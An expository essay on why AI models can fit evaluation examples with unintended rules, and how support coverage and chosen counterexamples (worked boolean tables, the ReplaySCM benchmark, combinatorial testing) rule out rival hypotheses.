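# Adding counterexamples to test and training sets to rule out alternative hypotheses

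## Why fitting the examples does not show which rule a model inferred

Many tests of AI systems are tests of induction, in which the system receives some examples and has to work out the rule behind them. Evaluators usually grade the system by counting its right answers on further examples. A high count shows that the system has found some rule that works on those examples, but not that it has found the rule the designer intended, because several rules can agree on every example checked and disagree elsewhere. To distinguish between these rules, evaluators can add examples until the set covers every local case the rule can apply to, or until it includes cases on which the competing rules give different answers.

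A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives an output for every possible input. Two formulas that always give the same outputs count as one hypothesis. *Training cases* are the examples a learner infers a rule from. *Held-out cases* are examples that the evaluator keeps back and uses only for scoring. A *rival hypothesis* fits all the evidence the learner has but differs from the intended rule on at least one possible input.

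Philosophers of science use the term "underdetermination" for cases where several hypotheses fit the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Counting the fruit would show what was bought, because each possible purchase contains a different number of pieces. The encyclopedia calls this underdetermination transient, since more evidence can remove it, and contrasts it with a permanent kind that would remain even given all possible evidence.

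### Eight patterns, six examples

Suppose an output Y depends on three binary inputs, A, B and C. The inputs can form eight patterns, and a hypothesis assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, so there are $2^8 = 256$ hypotheses. The intended rule is that Y is 1 when at least one of A and B is 1; C does nothing. A learner has seen six patterns, all but the two in which A and B are both 1. Four hypotheses fit:

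| A B C | Y in the training cases | OR: at least one of A, B | XOR: exactly one of A, B | OR, except when all three are 1 | XOR, or all three are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | unseen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | unseen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

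Now the evaluator draws held-out cases. If they come from the same six patterns, all four hypotheses get a perfect score, and it makes no difference whether there are ten such cases or ten thousand. (If the outputs were noisy, repeats would help to pin down the six known values. They would still say nothing about the other two.)

A single case with the pattern 1 1 0, whose true output is 1, eliminates both versions of XOR. This leaves two rules, OR and "OR, except when all three are 1". Adding the pattern 1 1 1, also with output 1, leaves only OR.

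Even when training examples cover most of the possible inputs, they can leave an evaluator with many rules that fit. As the textbook section *7.6 Limitations* on artint.info explains, $m$ binary inputs give $2^m$ patterns and $2^{2^m}$ hypotheses. Training examples that cover $n$ different patterns fix only those $n$ outputs, so $2^{2^m-n}$ hypotheses still fit. Ten inputs give 1,024 patterns, so a learner that has seen 1,000 of them, almost 98 percent, still has $2^{24}$ possible hypotheses, or nearly 17 million.

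The same textbook section gives the no-free-lunch theorem: for any two predictors, equally many of the functions that fit the training data favor each one on unseen inputs. In the table, OR predicts better than "OR, except when all three are 1" under two of the four possible rules and worse under the other two. A learner that settles on OR therefore has a preference that did not come from the six cases. Machine learning researchers call such a preference a bias, a usage that goes back at least to Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980).

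The most common bias is toward simple hypotheses. It doesn't decide between OR and XOR in the example above, because they have equally short formulas in any language that contains both operators. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary. Given three inputs x, y and z, the statement that an odd number of them are 1 is awkward to express using those inputs. But artint.info shows that the same eight patterns can be described with three other variables, a, b and c, so that this statement becomes a, and y becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are 1".

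Some tests build the preference for simplicity into the grading. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave language models incomplete descriptions of small invented worlds and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. For example, "all rodents are mammals" would explain why certain rats and squirrels are mammals, but so would one hypothesis about rats plus another about squirrels. An answer counts toward weak accuracy if it explains all the observations, but toward strong accuracy only if it matches the intended, simplest hypotheses. Models often produced valid explanations that were not the simplest ones. The gap between the two scores shows how often a model explains the observations with unintended hypotheses. But a model that fails only on strong accuracy has not contradicted any observation and only has a different bias from its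 examiners.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in ordinary trained networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) kept the model design and training data fixed and varied choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed. The resulting predictors did about equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behavior. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Relying on held-out data from the training distribution is much like continuing to draw from the six familiar patterns.

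### A causal system that an evaluator can run

The table has one rule and three inputs, whereas *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether language models can recover several linked rules at once. Each of its 1,300 problems is based on a structural causal model, here a system of six to ten yes/no variables. Three of the variables are *roots*, whose values come from outside the system. Every other variable has a *mechanism*, a formula that computes its value from other variables using *not*, *and*, *or*, *xor* and *iff* ("if and only if"). The dependencies never form a loop.

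An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its usual causes decide it. A *world* is a table of rows that one causal system produces under one intervention. The intervention may fix several variables, or none if the world is observational. In the benchmark's basic version, the model sees eight to eleven worlds, usually with ten to twelve rows each. The evaluator holds back eight more, produced under interventions the model hasn't seen.

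Interventions matter because a causal system may never produce some input patterns on its own. Suppose a root variable R determines X by X = R, and X determines Y by Y = X. Without interventions, X always equals R, so the rival hypothesis Y = R also fits every row, and passive observation cannot rule it out. Setting X to 1 in a row where R is 0 does rule it out, because Y is then 1 while the rival hypothesis predicts 0.

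The model's answer is a complete set of mechanisms, which Batzoglou scores by running them, a procedure called *replay*. For each row of each world, the scoring program sets the intervened variables to their assigned values, copies in the recorded values of the other roots, and computes every other variable from the submitted mechanisms in causal order. It scores only the computed values, by comparing them with the recorded ones. A submission is *train-exact* if it reproduces every scored cell of every training world.

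Batzoglou's smallest example has one root R and one other variable Y, with the mechanism Y = not R. In an observational row, R = 0 and Y = 1. In a second row, an intervention sets R to 1, and Y is 0. Y = not R fits both rows, while Y = R fits neither. A third candidate, which Batzoglou does not discuss, is "Y is always 1". It also fits the observational row, so the intervention row is needed to rule it out.

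The program never compares formulas, so Y = not (R and R) would get the same score as Y = not R. This fits the definition of a hypothesis, and the evaluator does not have to judge which of two equivalent formulas is right. But the program uses computed values to compute later ones, so an error in one mechanism can make later values wrong. A wrong value for Y therefore does not show that Y's own mechanism is wrong. A failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions without singling one out, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls holist underdetermination. In this setting, if an intervention fixes all of Y's inputs, a wrong value for Y must come from Y's own mechanism.

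Some submissions fitted every training world but failed on held-out ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced one three-input mechanism with the much shorter "X6 or X7", reproduced every training world, and then failed in one of the eight held-out worlds. On a different problem, the same model fitted all the training worlds with formulas about four times the size of the originals, but got five of the eight held-out worlds wrong. Length alone does not explain this failure, because xAI's Grok 4 wrote formulas two and a half times the size of the originals on a third problem and reproduced every world, training and held-out. That result covers only the worlds in the test, and Batzoglou states that the evidence does not guarantee identification of a unique causal system.

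### Two meanings of "training"

In ReplaySCM, the training worlds are text in a prompt. The model reads them and answers without any change to its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In much of machine learning, "training data" instead means examples that change the weights. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare learning from a prompt (in-context learning) to an open-book exam and further training of the weights (fine-tuning) to a closed-book one.

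The difference does not affect underdetermination, because six patterns leave the same four hypotheses wherever the learner finds them. It can affect which of the four the learner picks. Ghosh and colleagues taught artificial languages to 18 open models, of up to 13 billion parameters, in both ways and from the same strings. While the models had only partly learned a language, they assigned similar probabilities to strings either way. These probabilities diverged as proficiency rose with more examples.

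Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a larger gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their data included one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name before the description. The test reversed this order, giving a description and asking for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After simple fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had been training targets. Fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge.

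The models in both experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to newer models. Even so, if adding certain cases to a model's prompt steers it away from a rival rule, that does not show what fine-tuning on the same cases would do.

### What an answer does and how the model reached it

A model can give a right answer using a wrong rule, and its own explanation sometimes reveals the rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees colored grids before and after some change and applies the same change to a new grid. They asked for the rule as well as the new grid. When OpenAI's o3 worked from grids in text form, about 27 percent of its correct grids came with a rule that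 was unintended or wrong. About 7 percent of humans' correct grids did, though the researchers could not classify the rules for roughly another fifth.

One puzzle called for the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them, and returning the second smallest. That rule fitted all the demonstrations and gave the right grid on the test, so it is a rival hypothesis in the sense of the table above. Beger and colleagues found that the output agreed with the stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases they examined, but they warn that a stated rule may not reflect how the model solved the task.

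ReplaySCM closes part of this gap because the model must submit the rule itself as its answer. The program runs the submitted mechanisms, so it is clear which hypothesis is being tested. It is still unclear how the model arrived at those mechanisms. It may have eliminated alternatives one by one, or guessed a familiar formula that happened to fit.

Accurate predictions can leave unclear which rule a model inferred, even in a field with well-known laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a model to predict the paths of planets, and its predictions were accurate.

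The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a small dataset to output the force at each point of an orbit. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily, but the force law implied by this model's outputs was nonsensical.

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two systems follow the same hypothesis. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on 20 pairs of networks with different training histories. When the two networks in 16 of these pairs matched in accuracy, they still disagreed on about 3 percent of individual predictions, and their internal representations differed. More test cases could expose the disagreements in prediction, but detecting the internal differences requires another kind of evidence.

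In the extreme case, two systems give the same output for every input, so no counterexample can distinguish them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two such networks, one with feedback loops among its units and one that passes signals along a simple chain. They embody a single hypothesis under the definition used here, and even the full table of inputs and outputs would provide no evidence about which network produced it. Observing one interior unit, however, yields odds of 20 to 1 for the true network after about 17 trials, and observing all four units does so after about four.

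## Support coverage: which local cases the evidence contains

In the example with three inputs, an evaluator could list all eight patterns and see that two were missing. *Support coverage* is the share of a mechanism's possible local input patterns that occur in the training cases. "Local" means counting the patterns for one mechanism at a time. A system of ten binary variables has 1,024 possible rows, but a mechanism with three inputs has only eight possible input patterns.

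### How ReplaySCM counts patterns

Batzoglou counts patterns over small sets of variables that come before the target in the causal order, whether or not the target's mechanism uses them. A *local predecessor pattern* is one assignment of 0s and 1s to such a set. The sets contain three variables in nearly all the problems and four in a few. A set of three has eight patterns, so if six occur in the training worlds, its coverage is six eighths. Batzoglou gives the size of the sets, which I will call their width, but doesn't list the sets checked in each problem.

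One row counts toward many sets because it contains one pattern for each trio of a variable's predecessors. The last variable in a ten-variable system, for example, has nine predecessors, which form 84 trios. The first variable after the roots is the simplest case because its only predecessors are the three roots. These form a single trio, whose eight patterns are all the inputs the variable's mechanism can receive.

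The count leaves out any row in which an intervention sets the target itself. Suppose Y is normally 1 when its inputs are all 0, and an experimenter sets Y to 0 in such a row. The experimenter chose that 0, so the row contains no evidence about what Y's mechanism would have produced. Replay does not score that cell either. Rows in which an intervention sets only Y's inputs still count, because the mechanism responds to whatever values its inputs have.

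Without such interventions, coverage can be far from complete. Let A be computed as "R1 and R2" from two roots, and let Y come later. R1, R2 and A have eight possible patterns, but without an intervention on A, the roots determine its value and only four patterns can occur. Passive observation therefore covers at most half of the patterns, however many rows it supplies. Setting A to the opposite of the value the roots give it produces the other four.

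Other patterns are possible without intervention but rare. In ReplaySCM, the chance that a root is 1 varies between worlds, from 0.2 to 0.8. When it is 0.2 for all three roots, they are all 1 in fewer than 1% of rows, so that world will usually contain no such row.

Each intervention on a variable gives new patterns to the mechanisms that use it, but the affected rows no longer count as evidence about the variable's own mechanism. To balance these effects, Batzoglou's stricter problems require three or four worlds in which the assigned values differ from row to row, and they allow interventions on any one computed variable in at most four or five worlds.

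Yang and Zhang (2026) found that language-model agents working from observation alone were much better at prediction than at identifying causal structure. On systems of six variables, GPT-5.2 reached 92 percent accuracy on the task, but its proposed causal links scored only 0.471 on a scale where 1 means exactly the right links. The links were more accurate when agents combined observation with intervention. Missing patterns in the evidence probably don't fully explain the gap, since Yang and Zhang also found that agents tended to stop investigating too early.

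*Identification of genetic networks by strategic gene disruptions and gene overexpressions* (2003) analyzed how many experiments it takes to identify a network of on/off genes when each experiment can switch several genes off and force others on.

### A wrong rule that fitted every training row

One of Batzoglou's case studies shows what a gap in coverage can hide. The intended mechanism for a variable X5 has four inputs: X5 is 1 when "X3 and X6" has the same truth value as "X4 or X7". GPT-5.4 submitted a different formula. In words, X5 is 1 in either of these situations:

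- X3 is 1, and either X4 is 1 or X6 equals X7.
- X6 is 1 and the other three inputs are 0.

The submission matched the training data exactly. It got 97 percent of the individual held-out cells right but failed in two of the eight held-out worlds.

Evaluating both formulas on all sixteen input patterns shows where they differ. Each entry below gives the intended output, then the submitted one.

| X3 X4 | X6 X7 = 0 0 | X6 X7 = 0 1 | X6 X7 = 1 0 | X6 X7 = 1 1 |
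|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | **1 / 0** | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 0 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 1 1 | **0 / 1** | **0 / 1** | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The rules give different values of X5 for the input patterns 0000, 1100 and 1101, written in the order X3, X4, X6, X7. None of these patterns can have occurred in a training row where X5 was scored. During replay, the submission's X5 formula received the recorded values of all four inputs, so any of the three would have caused an error, and the submission made no errors on the training worlds. Batzoglou directly confirms that 0000 was absent. A held-out world reached that pattern by setting X2, X3 and X6 row by row, and the intended rule gave 1 there while the submission gave 0.

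Gaps like this can easily arise by chance. Batzoglou's stricter problems require at least 33, 40 or 44 scored cells for each computed variable. If sixteen patterns were equally likely, 33 random rows would miss about two of them on average, and 44 rows would miss about one.

Checking coverage at width three would have caught this submission if the sets checked had included the trio X3, X4, X6. The patterns 1100 and 1101 are the only two in which X3 and X4 are 1 and X6 is 0. Both are absent, so the trio's pattern 110 is absent too, and adding a case with that pattern would have refuted the formula.

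The missing 0000 is harder to detect because every trio of its inputs could have appeared as 000 in 0001, 0010, 0100 or 1000. A slightly better wrong answer is the intended formula with the extra condition that at least one of the four inputs is 1. This rule is wrong only on 0000, so it would fit a training set that contained the other fifteen patterns, even though that set has complete coverage at width three.

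### What full coverage proves

If there is no noise and every variable is visible, as ReplaySCM assumes, the evidence fixes a mechanism when the solver knows which $k$ variables it uses and all $2^k$ patterns of those variables occur in scored rows. No other input remains on which a rival mechanism could differ. The first variable after the roots meets this condition once its eight patterns have occurred, as long as the solver knows that only the roots come before it.

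Usually the solver must also work out which variables Y depends on, and then the guarantee fails even in the smallest case. Suppose Y depends on either x1 or x2, and the training cases are (0, 0) with Y = 0 and (1, 1) with Y = 1. Both values of each variable appear in training, but "copy x1" and "copy x2" both fit the data.

Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara (2000), in *Algorithms for Identifying Boolean Networks and Related Biological Networks*, give a larger example, with six rows and six possible inputs. None of the rules discussed below uses x5, and without that column only four different rows remain:

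| x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x6 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Their algorithm looks for rules of the form "one variable is 1 and another is 0" and finds three that fit: "x1 and not x4", "x3 and not x4", and "x3 and not x6". Rules of other forms also fit, such as "x2 and x3".

The rules "x3 and not x4" and "x3 and not x6" disagree only when x3 is 1 and x4 differs from x6, which never happens in the table. Yet the table contains all four combinations of values for x3 and x4, and all four for x3 and x6, so someone who knew which pair the rule used could read off the whole rule. Checking each pair separately therefore misses the gap, which involves x3, x4 and x6 together.

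### Why twice as many variables are enough

The example suggests a general condition. Let $f$ be the intended rule, and suppose that $f$ and every rival the solver may propose use at most $k$ variables each. Any rival $g$ disagrees with $f$ on some input, since it is a different hypothesis. Whether they disagree depends only on the variables that $f$ or $g$ uses, of which there are at most $2k$. So some pattern over at most $2k$ variables separates $f$ from $g$.

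If the training cases contain every pattern over every set of $2k$ variables, they contain this one, and the recorded output refutes $g$. The same argument works for every other rival, so $f$ is the only rule left. (When the system offers fewer than $2k$ possible inputs, every pattern over all of them will do.)

A width of $2k-1$ does not always suffice. Let $f$ be 1 when an odd number of variables in one group of $k$ are 1, and let $g$ be the same rule for a separate group of $k$. Suppose the data consists of all rows with an even total number of 1s across the two groups. Each row then has an odd number of 1s in both groups or an even number in both, so $f$ and $g$ agree. Yet any $2k-1$ of the variables take every possible combination of values, because the remaining variable can make the total even. With $k=1$, the rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the rules are the two copying rules from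 before.

More generally, if the intended rule uses $k$ inputs and a rival uses $j$, a width of $k+j$ guarantees a case that separates them. Width three therefore separates a two-input rule from every one-input rival, but it may not separate it from every two-input rival. It may not separate a three-input rule even from every one-input rival.

For example, let x4 be 1 when an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and let Y follow the same rule. Eight rows without interventions, one for each pattern of x1, x2 and x3, contain all eight patterns of every trio among the four variables, so coverage at width three is complete. But x4 and Y are equal in every row, so "copy x4" fits perfectly. An intervention that flipped x4 would refute the copying rule, but the coverage figure doesn't show that one is needed.

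This matters in practice for ReplaySCM. Most of its problems allow mechanisms with up to four inputs. Separating two four-input rules by coverage alone can require all 256 patterns of eight variables, while a problem in the basic version usually has about 80 to 130 training rows. Submissions can also use more inputs than the original mechanism, so the intended $k$ does not limit how many inputs a rival rule can have. In problems that hide the causal order, a model may also try to compute a variable from one that actually comes later, and predecessor patterns do not include those later variables.

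A problem with complete width-three coverage does not necessarily have a surviving rival. The $2k$ condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a much smaller set of rows can happen to refute every rival. After coverage reaches 100 percent, the most heavily checked version of the benchmark adds worlds that refute particular rivals, in case any have survived.

### How many random rows it takes

The number of examples needed to meet this condition can grow slowly with the size of the system. Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara (1999), in *Identification of genetic networks from a small number of gene expression patterns*, proved a theorem of this kind for Boolean networks, a model of gene regulation in which every gene is on or off and its next state depends on the current states of certain genes. As *Exact Identification of the Structure of a Probabilistic Boolean Network from Samples*, by Cheng,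 Mori and colleagues, restates the result, a number of randomly selected transitions proportional to $\log n$ identifies a network of $n$ genes with high probability if no gene has more than some fixed number of inputs. With no limit on the inputs, identifying the network takes all $2^n$ transitions.

The $2k$ argument gives a simple way to see where the logarithm comes from. In a uniformly random row, a particular pattern over $2k$ binary variables appears with probability $4^{-k}$. The chance that $m$ independent rows all miss it is $(1-4^{-k})^m$. There are $\binom{n}{2k}4^k$ such patterns to worry about, so

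$$P(\text{some pattern is missing}) \le \binom{n}{2k}\,4^k\,(1-4^{-k})^m .$$

The number of patterns grows as a power of $n$, while each extra row multiplies the bound by a constant below 1. For rules with up to two inputs, getting the bound below 1 percent takes 198 random rows with ten variables and 494 with a thousand. The number of inputs matters much more. With ten variables, allowing rules of up to three inputs raises the requirement from 198 rows to 897.

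These calculations do not carry over directly to ReplaySCM because they assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, whereas in a causal system the earlier variables constrain one another. In a Boolean network the output belongs to the next time step, so an experimenter who can start the network in any state can produce any input pattern. Within a ReplaySCM row, some patterns require an intervention, as with A and its two roots. However, a designer who chooses rows deliberately can cover the patterns with far fewer rows than random sampling needs.

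### The same count in software testing

Software testers have a similar problem when a program has too many settings to try every configuration. In *t-way combinatorial testing*, the tests must include every combination of values for every set of $t$ settings. With three on/off settings and $t=2$, four tests are enough: 000, 011, 101 and 110. ReplaySCM's measure counts combinations in the same way, with $t=3$ in nearly all problems, but only for predecessors and only in rows where the target's mechanism runs.

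A complete t-way suite triggers any fault that appears whenever $t$ or fewer settings have particular values. GPT-5.4's formula for X5 was wrong whenever X3 and X4 were 1 and X6 was 0, so a complete 3-way suite would trigger that fault. The formula also had a fault that required four particular values, which a 3-way suite can miss.

Testers who stop at a small $t$ assume that real faults involve few settings. That may be a reasonable assumption for programs, because people write them in pieces that each depend on a few settings. I see less reason to assume it about the formulas a language model might produce to fit a table, especially when the benchmark's language includes *xor*, whose output changes whenever any one input flips.

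### A fair test of language understanding

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) applied the idea of local coverage to networks that learn by changing their weights. They asked whether a network that fails on new sentences is itself at fault, or whether its training data lacked what any learner would need.

In a task with a tree structure, small functions combine the parts of an input step by step. A baseline learner knows the tree and memorizes each function's output for each input seen in training. A training set is *fair* if this baseline learns the whole task perfectly from it. A training set is guaranteed to be fair if every function in the tree receives each of its possible inputs in at least one training example.

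Their smallest illustration has eight sentences of propositional logic. Each has the form "if P then Q", where P is true or false and Q is a truth value with either *not* or an operator that changes nothing in front of it. Four sentences make a fair training set:

- if true, then (unchanged) false
- if true, then not false
- if false, then not true
- if false, then (unchanged) true

Together they cover all four combinations of truth values for "if ... then" and both truth values for each of the other operators, so the baseline can evaluate the four sentences it hasn't seen.

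The learner can do so only because it is given the tree and the correct value at every step. If it had only the four sentences and their final truth values, the rule "every sentence is true except the first on the list" would fit equally well, but that rule gives the wrong value for "if true, then not true". Covering the local functions is enough here because the learner has already been given what those functions are.

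The main experiment used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Geiger and colleagues generated sentences from a template with quantifiers (*some*, *every*, *no*, *not every*), optional negation and modifiers, and 100 words for each kind of noun, verb or modifier. They labeled the examples with a theorem prover. The local functions include one for each pair of quantifiers. For instance, "every animal eats" entails "some dog eats" because dogs are animals, so the function for *every*/*some* converts a relation between "animal" and "dog" into a relation between longer phrases. A fair training set has to contain each pair of quantifiers with every relation that can occur with it.

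The template allows more than $10^{26}$ examples. The training set contained 500,000, chosen so that the local functions received all their inputs with as little redundancy as possible. The networks also received the correct relation for the phrases inside each sentence pair, as the definition of fairness requires. The baseline learned the task perfectly. Four standard networks scored between 47 and 54 percent on new sentence pairs, where guessing would score about 33 percent, and one of the four had scored 98 percent on its training data. Two networks whose structure followed the same tree as the baseline scored 80 and 90 percent on new pairs.

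Networks of that size and age are weak evidence about current language models, but the logic of the result is still useful. Geiger and colleagues could rule out a missing local case as the explanation for a failure, which some earlier studies could not. One of those studies held out for testing every example in which a certain pair of quantifiers appeared with a certain relation, so a model could not have learned the output for that combination from the training data, however well it combined known functions.

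I would put less weight on the word "fair". The training set singles out the intended rule for a learner that assumes the tree. A network without that assumption has many more hypotheses available, and the one that scored 98 percent in training had evidently found something else that fitted almost all of the data. It is reasonable to say that the network lacked the right bias, and the authors trace the failure to architecture, but the examples alone had not excluded what it learned.

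More training coverage can also make a test too easy. In *Evaluating NLU Models with Harder Generalization Tasks*, Geiger describes first splitting such data at random. Every combination of quantifiers, modifiers and negation then appeared in training, so a network could succeed by memorizing them. In the fair but difficult version, training covers the inputs of each local function, but many combinations of those functions appear only in the test. As Geiger and colleagues added redundant training examples, the tree-shaped networks soon performed perfectly, while the standard networks didn't improve much until the task was close to memorization.

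### Noise, continuous values and ordinary language

Counting patterns is simple when inputs are binary and outputs never vary. With noise, seeing a pattern once is not enough because the recorded output may be wrong. Akutsu and colleagues consider accepting any rule that makes fewer than $K$ errors. A rival rule that is wrong on only one pattern would then be accepted unless that pattern occurs at least $K$ times, or more often if noise hides some of the rule's errors. A useful coverage figure would have to count repetitions as well as distinct patterns.

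Repeating observations cannot always show which inputs a random mechanism uses. Cheng and colleagues give an example with three binary inputs, in which a system picks one of two rules each time. One system picks between "x1 and x2" and "x1 and not x2". Another picks between "x1 and x3" and "x1 and not x3". If each rule is equally likely, both systems always output 0 when x1 is 0, and output 0 or 1 with equal probability when x1 is 1. An observer who saw all eight input patterns repeated forever still could not tell whether x2 or x3 was involved.

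Continuous inputs have no finite list of patterns. Suppose a heater switches off above some temperature, and it was on at 20 degrees and off at 24. Every threshold between those two readings fits. A test at 22 degrees halves the range and further tests narrow it, but any finite number of readings leaves infinitely many hypotheses. An evaluator can instead report the size of the region where the remaining hypotheses disagree. This assumes a single threshold. Without that assumption, the heater might do anything between two readings. An evaluator can also divide the scale into bins and report the percentage that contain readings, but this coverage percentage supports a conclusion only if behavior is roughly constant within each bin.

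Geiger and colleagues could list the local functions because they wrote the grammar. With real text, an evaluator has to choose features, such as negation or sentence length, and check that their combinations occur, so coverage is complete only relative to those features. Geiger recounts a case from question answering in which researchers added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage, and the average score of 16 published models fell from 75 to 36 percent. Training on such passages fixed the weakness, but the models failed again when the misleading sentence came at the beginning. A checklist that included "contains a misleading sentence" but not the sentence's position would have shown full coverage after this training.

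## Counterexamples: cases on which rival hypotheses disagree

The checklist in Geiger's question-answering example left out the position of the misleading sentence because nobody had thought to vary it. An evaluator can instead start from a wrong rule that a model might have learned and look for an input on which the rule fails. Suppose the retrained models had learned to ignore the last sentence of every passage. That rule works whenever the misleading sentence comes last, but it can fail when the misleading sentence comes first or when the last sentence contains the answer.

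A *separating case* for two hypotheses is an input on which they give different outputs, so the true output refutes at least one of them. A *counterexample* is a separating case, together with its true output, that someone adds to a training or test set to refute a particular rival hypothesis. Separation concerns which rivals the inputs refuted, unlike support coverage, which measures only which inputs occurred.

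### Errors, adversarial examples and random additions

Machine learning researchers often use "counterexample" for any input that a model gets wrong. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) made artificial road scenes by placing pictures of cars on photographs of roads, so they knew where every car was. They collected the scenes on which a car detector missed too many cars or reported too many that weren't there. They added these scenes to the training set and retrained the detector.

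An error of this kind shows that the detector's current rule is wrong, but the rule may not be a rival hypothesis. If the detector also fails on some of its original training images, its rule was already inconsistent with the training data. A case can also separate two hypotheses without causing an error. For example, the pattern 1 1 0 separates OR from XOR, and a model that has learned OR answers it correctly. That answer is informative because a model using XOR would have failed.

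An adversarial example is an input altered to make a particular model fail, often by changing a few pixel values. The model's rule and the intended rule disagree on it, but usually nobody can state the model's rule, so it is hard to tell which other hypotheses the example rules out. Dreossi and colleagues preferred to change meaningful features of a road scene, such as a car's position, and they tabulated the features of the misclassified scenes. Someone might use such a table to form a testable hypothesis, for example that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

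A random extra example separates two rules only by luck. On three binary inputs, OR and "OR, except when all three are 1" disagree on one of the eight possible patterns. Ten random patterns would all miss it about a quarter of the time, and it takes 35 to bring that chance below 1 percent. A designer who has thought of both rules can add that pattern directly.

### Choosing the case that refutes the most rivals

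With many rivals, a designer can choose cases by a simple procedure:

1. List the rivals that fit the current training cases.
2. Run the intended rule on a number of candidate cases to get their true outputs.
3. Add the candidate that refutes the most rivals.
4. Cross off the refuted rivals and repeat until none remain or no candidate refutes any more.

Suppose Y is 1 when A and B are both 1, and C does nothing. The training cases are 0 0 0 with Y = 0 and 1 1 1 with Y = 1. The designer considers every rule that copies one input or joins two inputs with *and* or *or*. There are nine such rules, and all of them fit, so the intended rule has eight rivals. The six unused patterns are the candidates:

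| A B C | True Y | Rivals that give a different output | Number refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | 0 | C; A or C; B or C | 3 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | B; A or B; B or C | 3 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | B; C; B and C; A or B; A or C; B or C | 6 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | A; A or B; A or C | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | A; C; A and C; A or B; A or C; B or C | 6 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | C; A and C; B and C | 3 |

The designer adds 0 1 1, which refutes as many rivals as any other pattern. This leaves only "A" and "A and C". Both give 1 on the pattern 1 0 1, where the true output is 0. Adding that pattern refutes both, so the two cases eliminate all eight rivals.

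Suppose the designer had added 0 0 1, 0 1 0 and 1 0 0 instead. The training set would cover five of the eight patterns rather than four, but "A and C" and "B and C" would both still fit it.

Success depends on which rival hypotheses are listed. The rule "all three are 1" was not listed, and it fits all four cases in the better training set. Only the pattern 1 1 0 would refute it.

Choosing the best case at each step does not always give the smallest set. Suppose there are six rivals and three candidate cases. The first case refutes rivals 1, 2 and 3, the second refutes 4, 5 and 6, and the third refutes 1, 2, 4 and 5. The procedure starts with the third case, which refutes the most rivals, and then needs the other two, although those two alone would have been enough. This usually matters little for a benchmark, since the main drawback of an extra case is a longer prompt.

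### What one yes/no answer can guarantee

The designer could eliminate six of eight rivals with one case because the designer already knew the true output. A solver who is trying to discover the rule does not know it. If $n$ hypotheses fit the evidence, a test input divides them into $n_0$ that give 0 and $n_1$ that give 1. The answer eliminates one of these groups. In the worst case it eliminates the smaller one, and the number left is

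$$\max(n_0, n_1) \ge \frac{n}{2}.$$

A yes/no test therefore can't be guaranteed to remove more than half of the hypotheses. In the worst case, at least $n/2^t$ hypotheses remain after $t$ tests, so finding the rule takes at least $\log_2 n$ tests. Nine hypotheses can require four tests, because three yes/no answers can distinguish only eight possibilities.

A solver may not have a test that halves the number of remaining hypotheses. Each of the six patterns in the table divides the nine hypotheses into a group of six and a group of three, so the solver's first test is only guaranteed to remove three. ReplaySCM's worlds are more informative than a single yes/no test because each world contains many rows, most with several scored values.

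A teacher who knows the rule can identify it with fewer examples than a solver needs. The *teaching dimension* of a set of hypotheses is the smallest number of well-chosen examples that is enough to single out any member of the set. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, credit the idea to Goldman and Kearns (1995). The teaching dimension of the nine rules above is two, because any single case leaves at least three rules possible, but for each rule some pair of cases refutes all the others.

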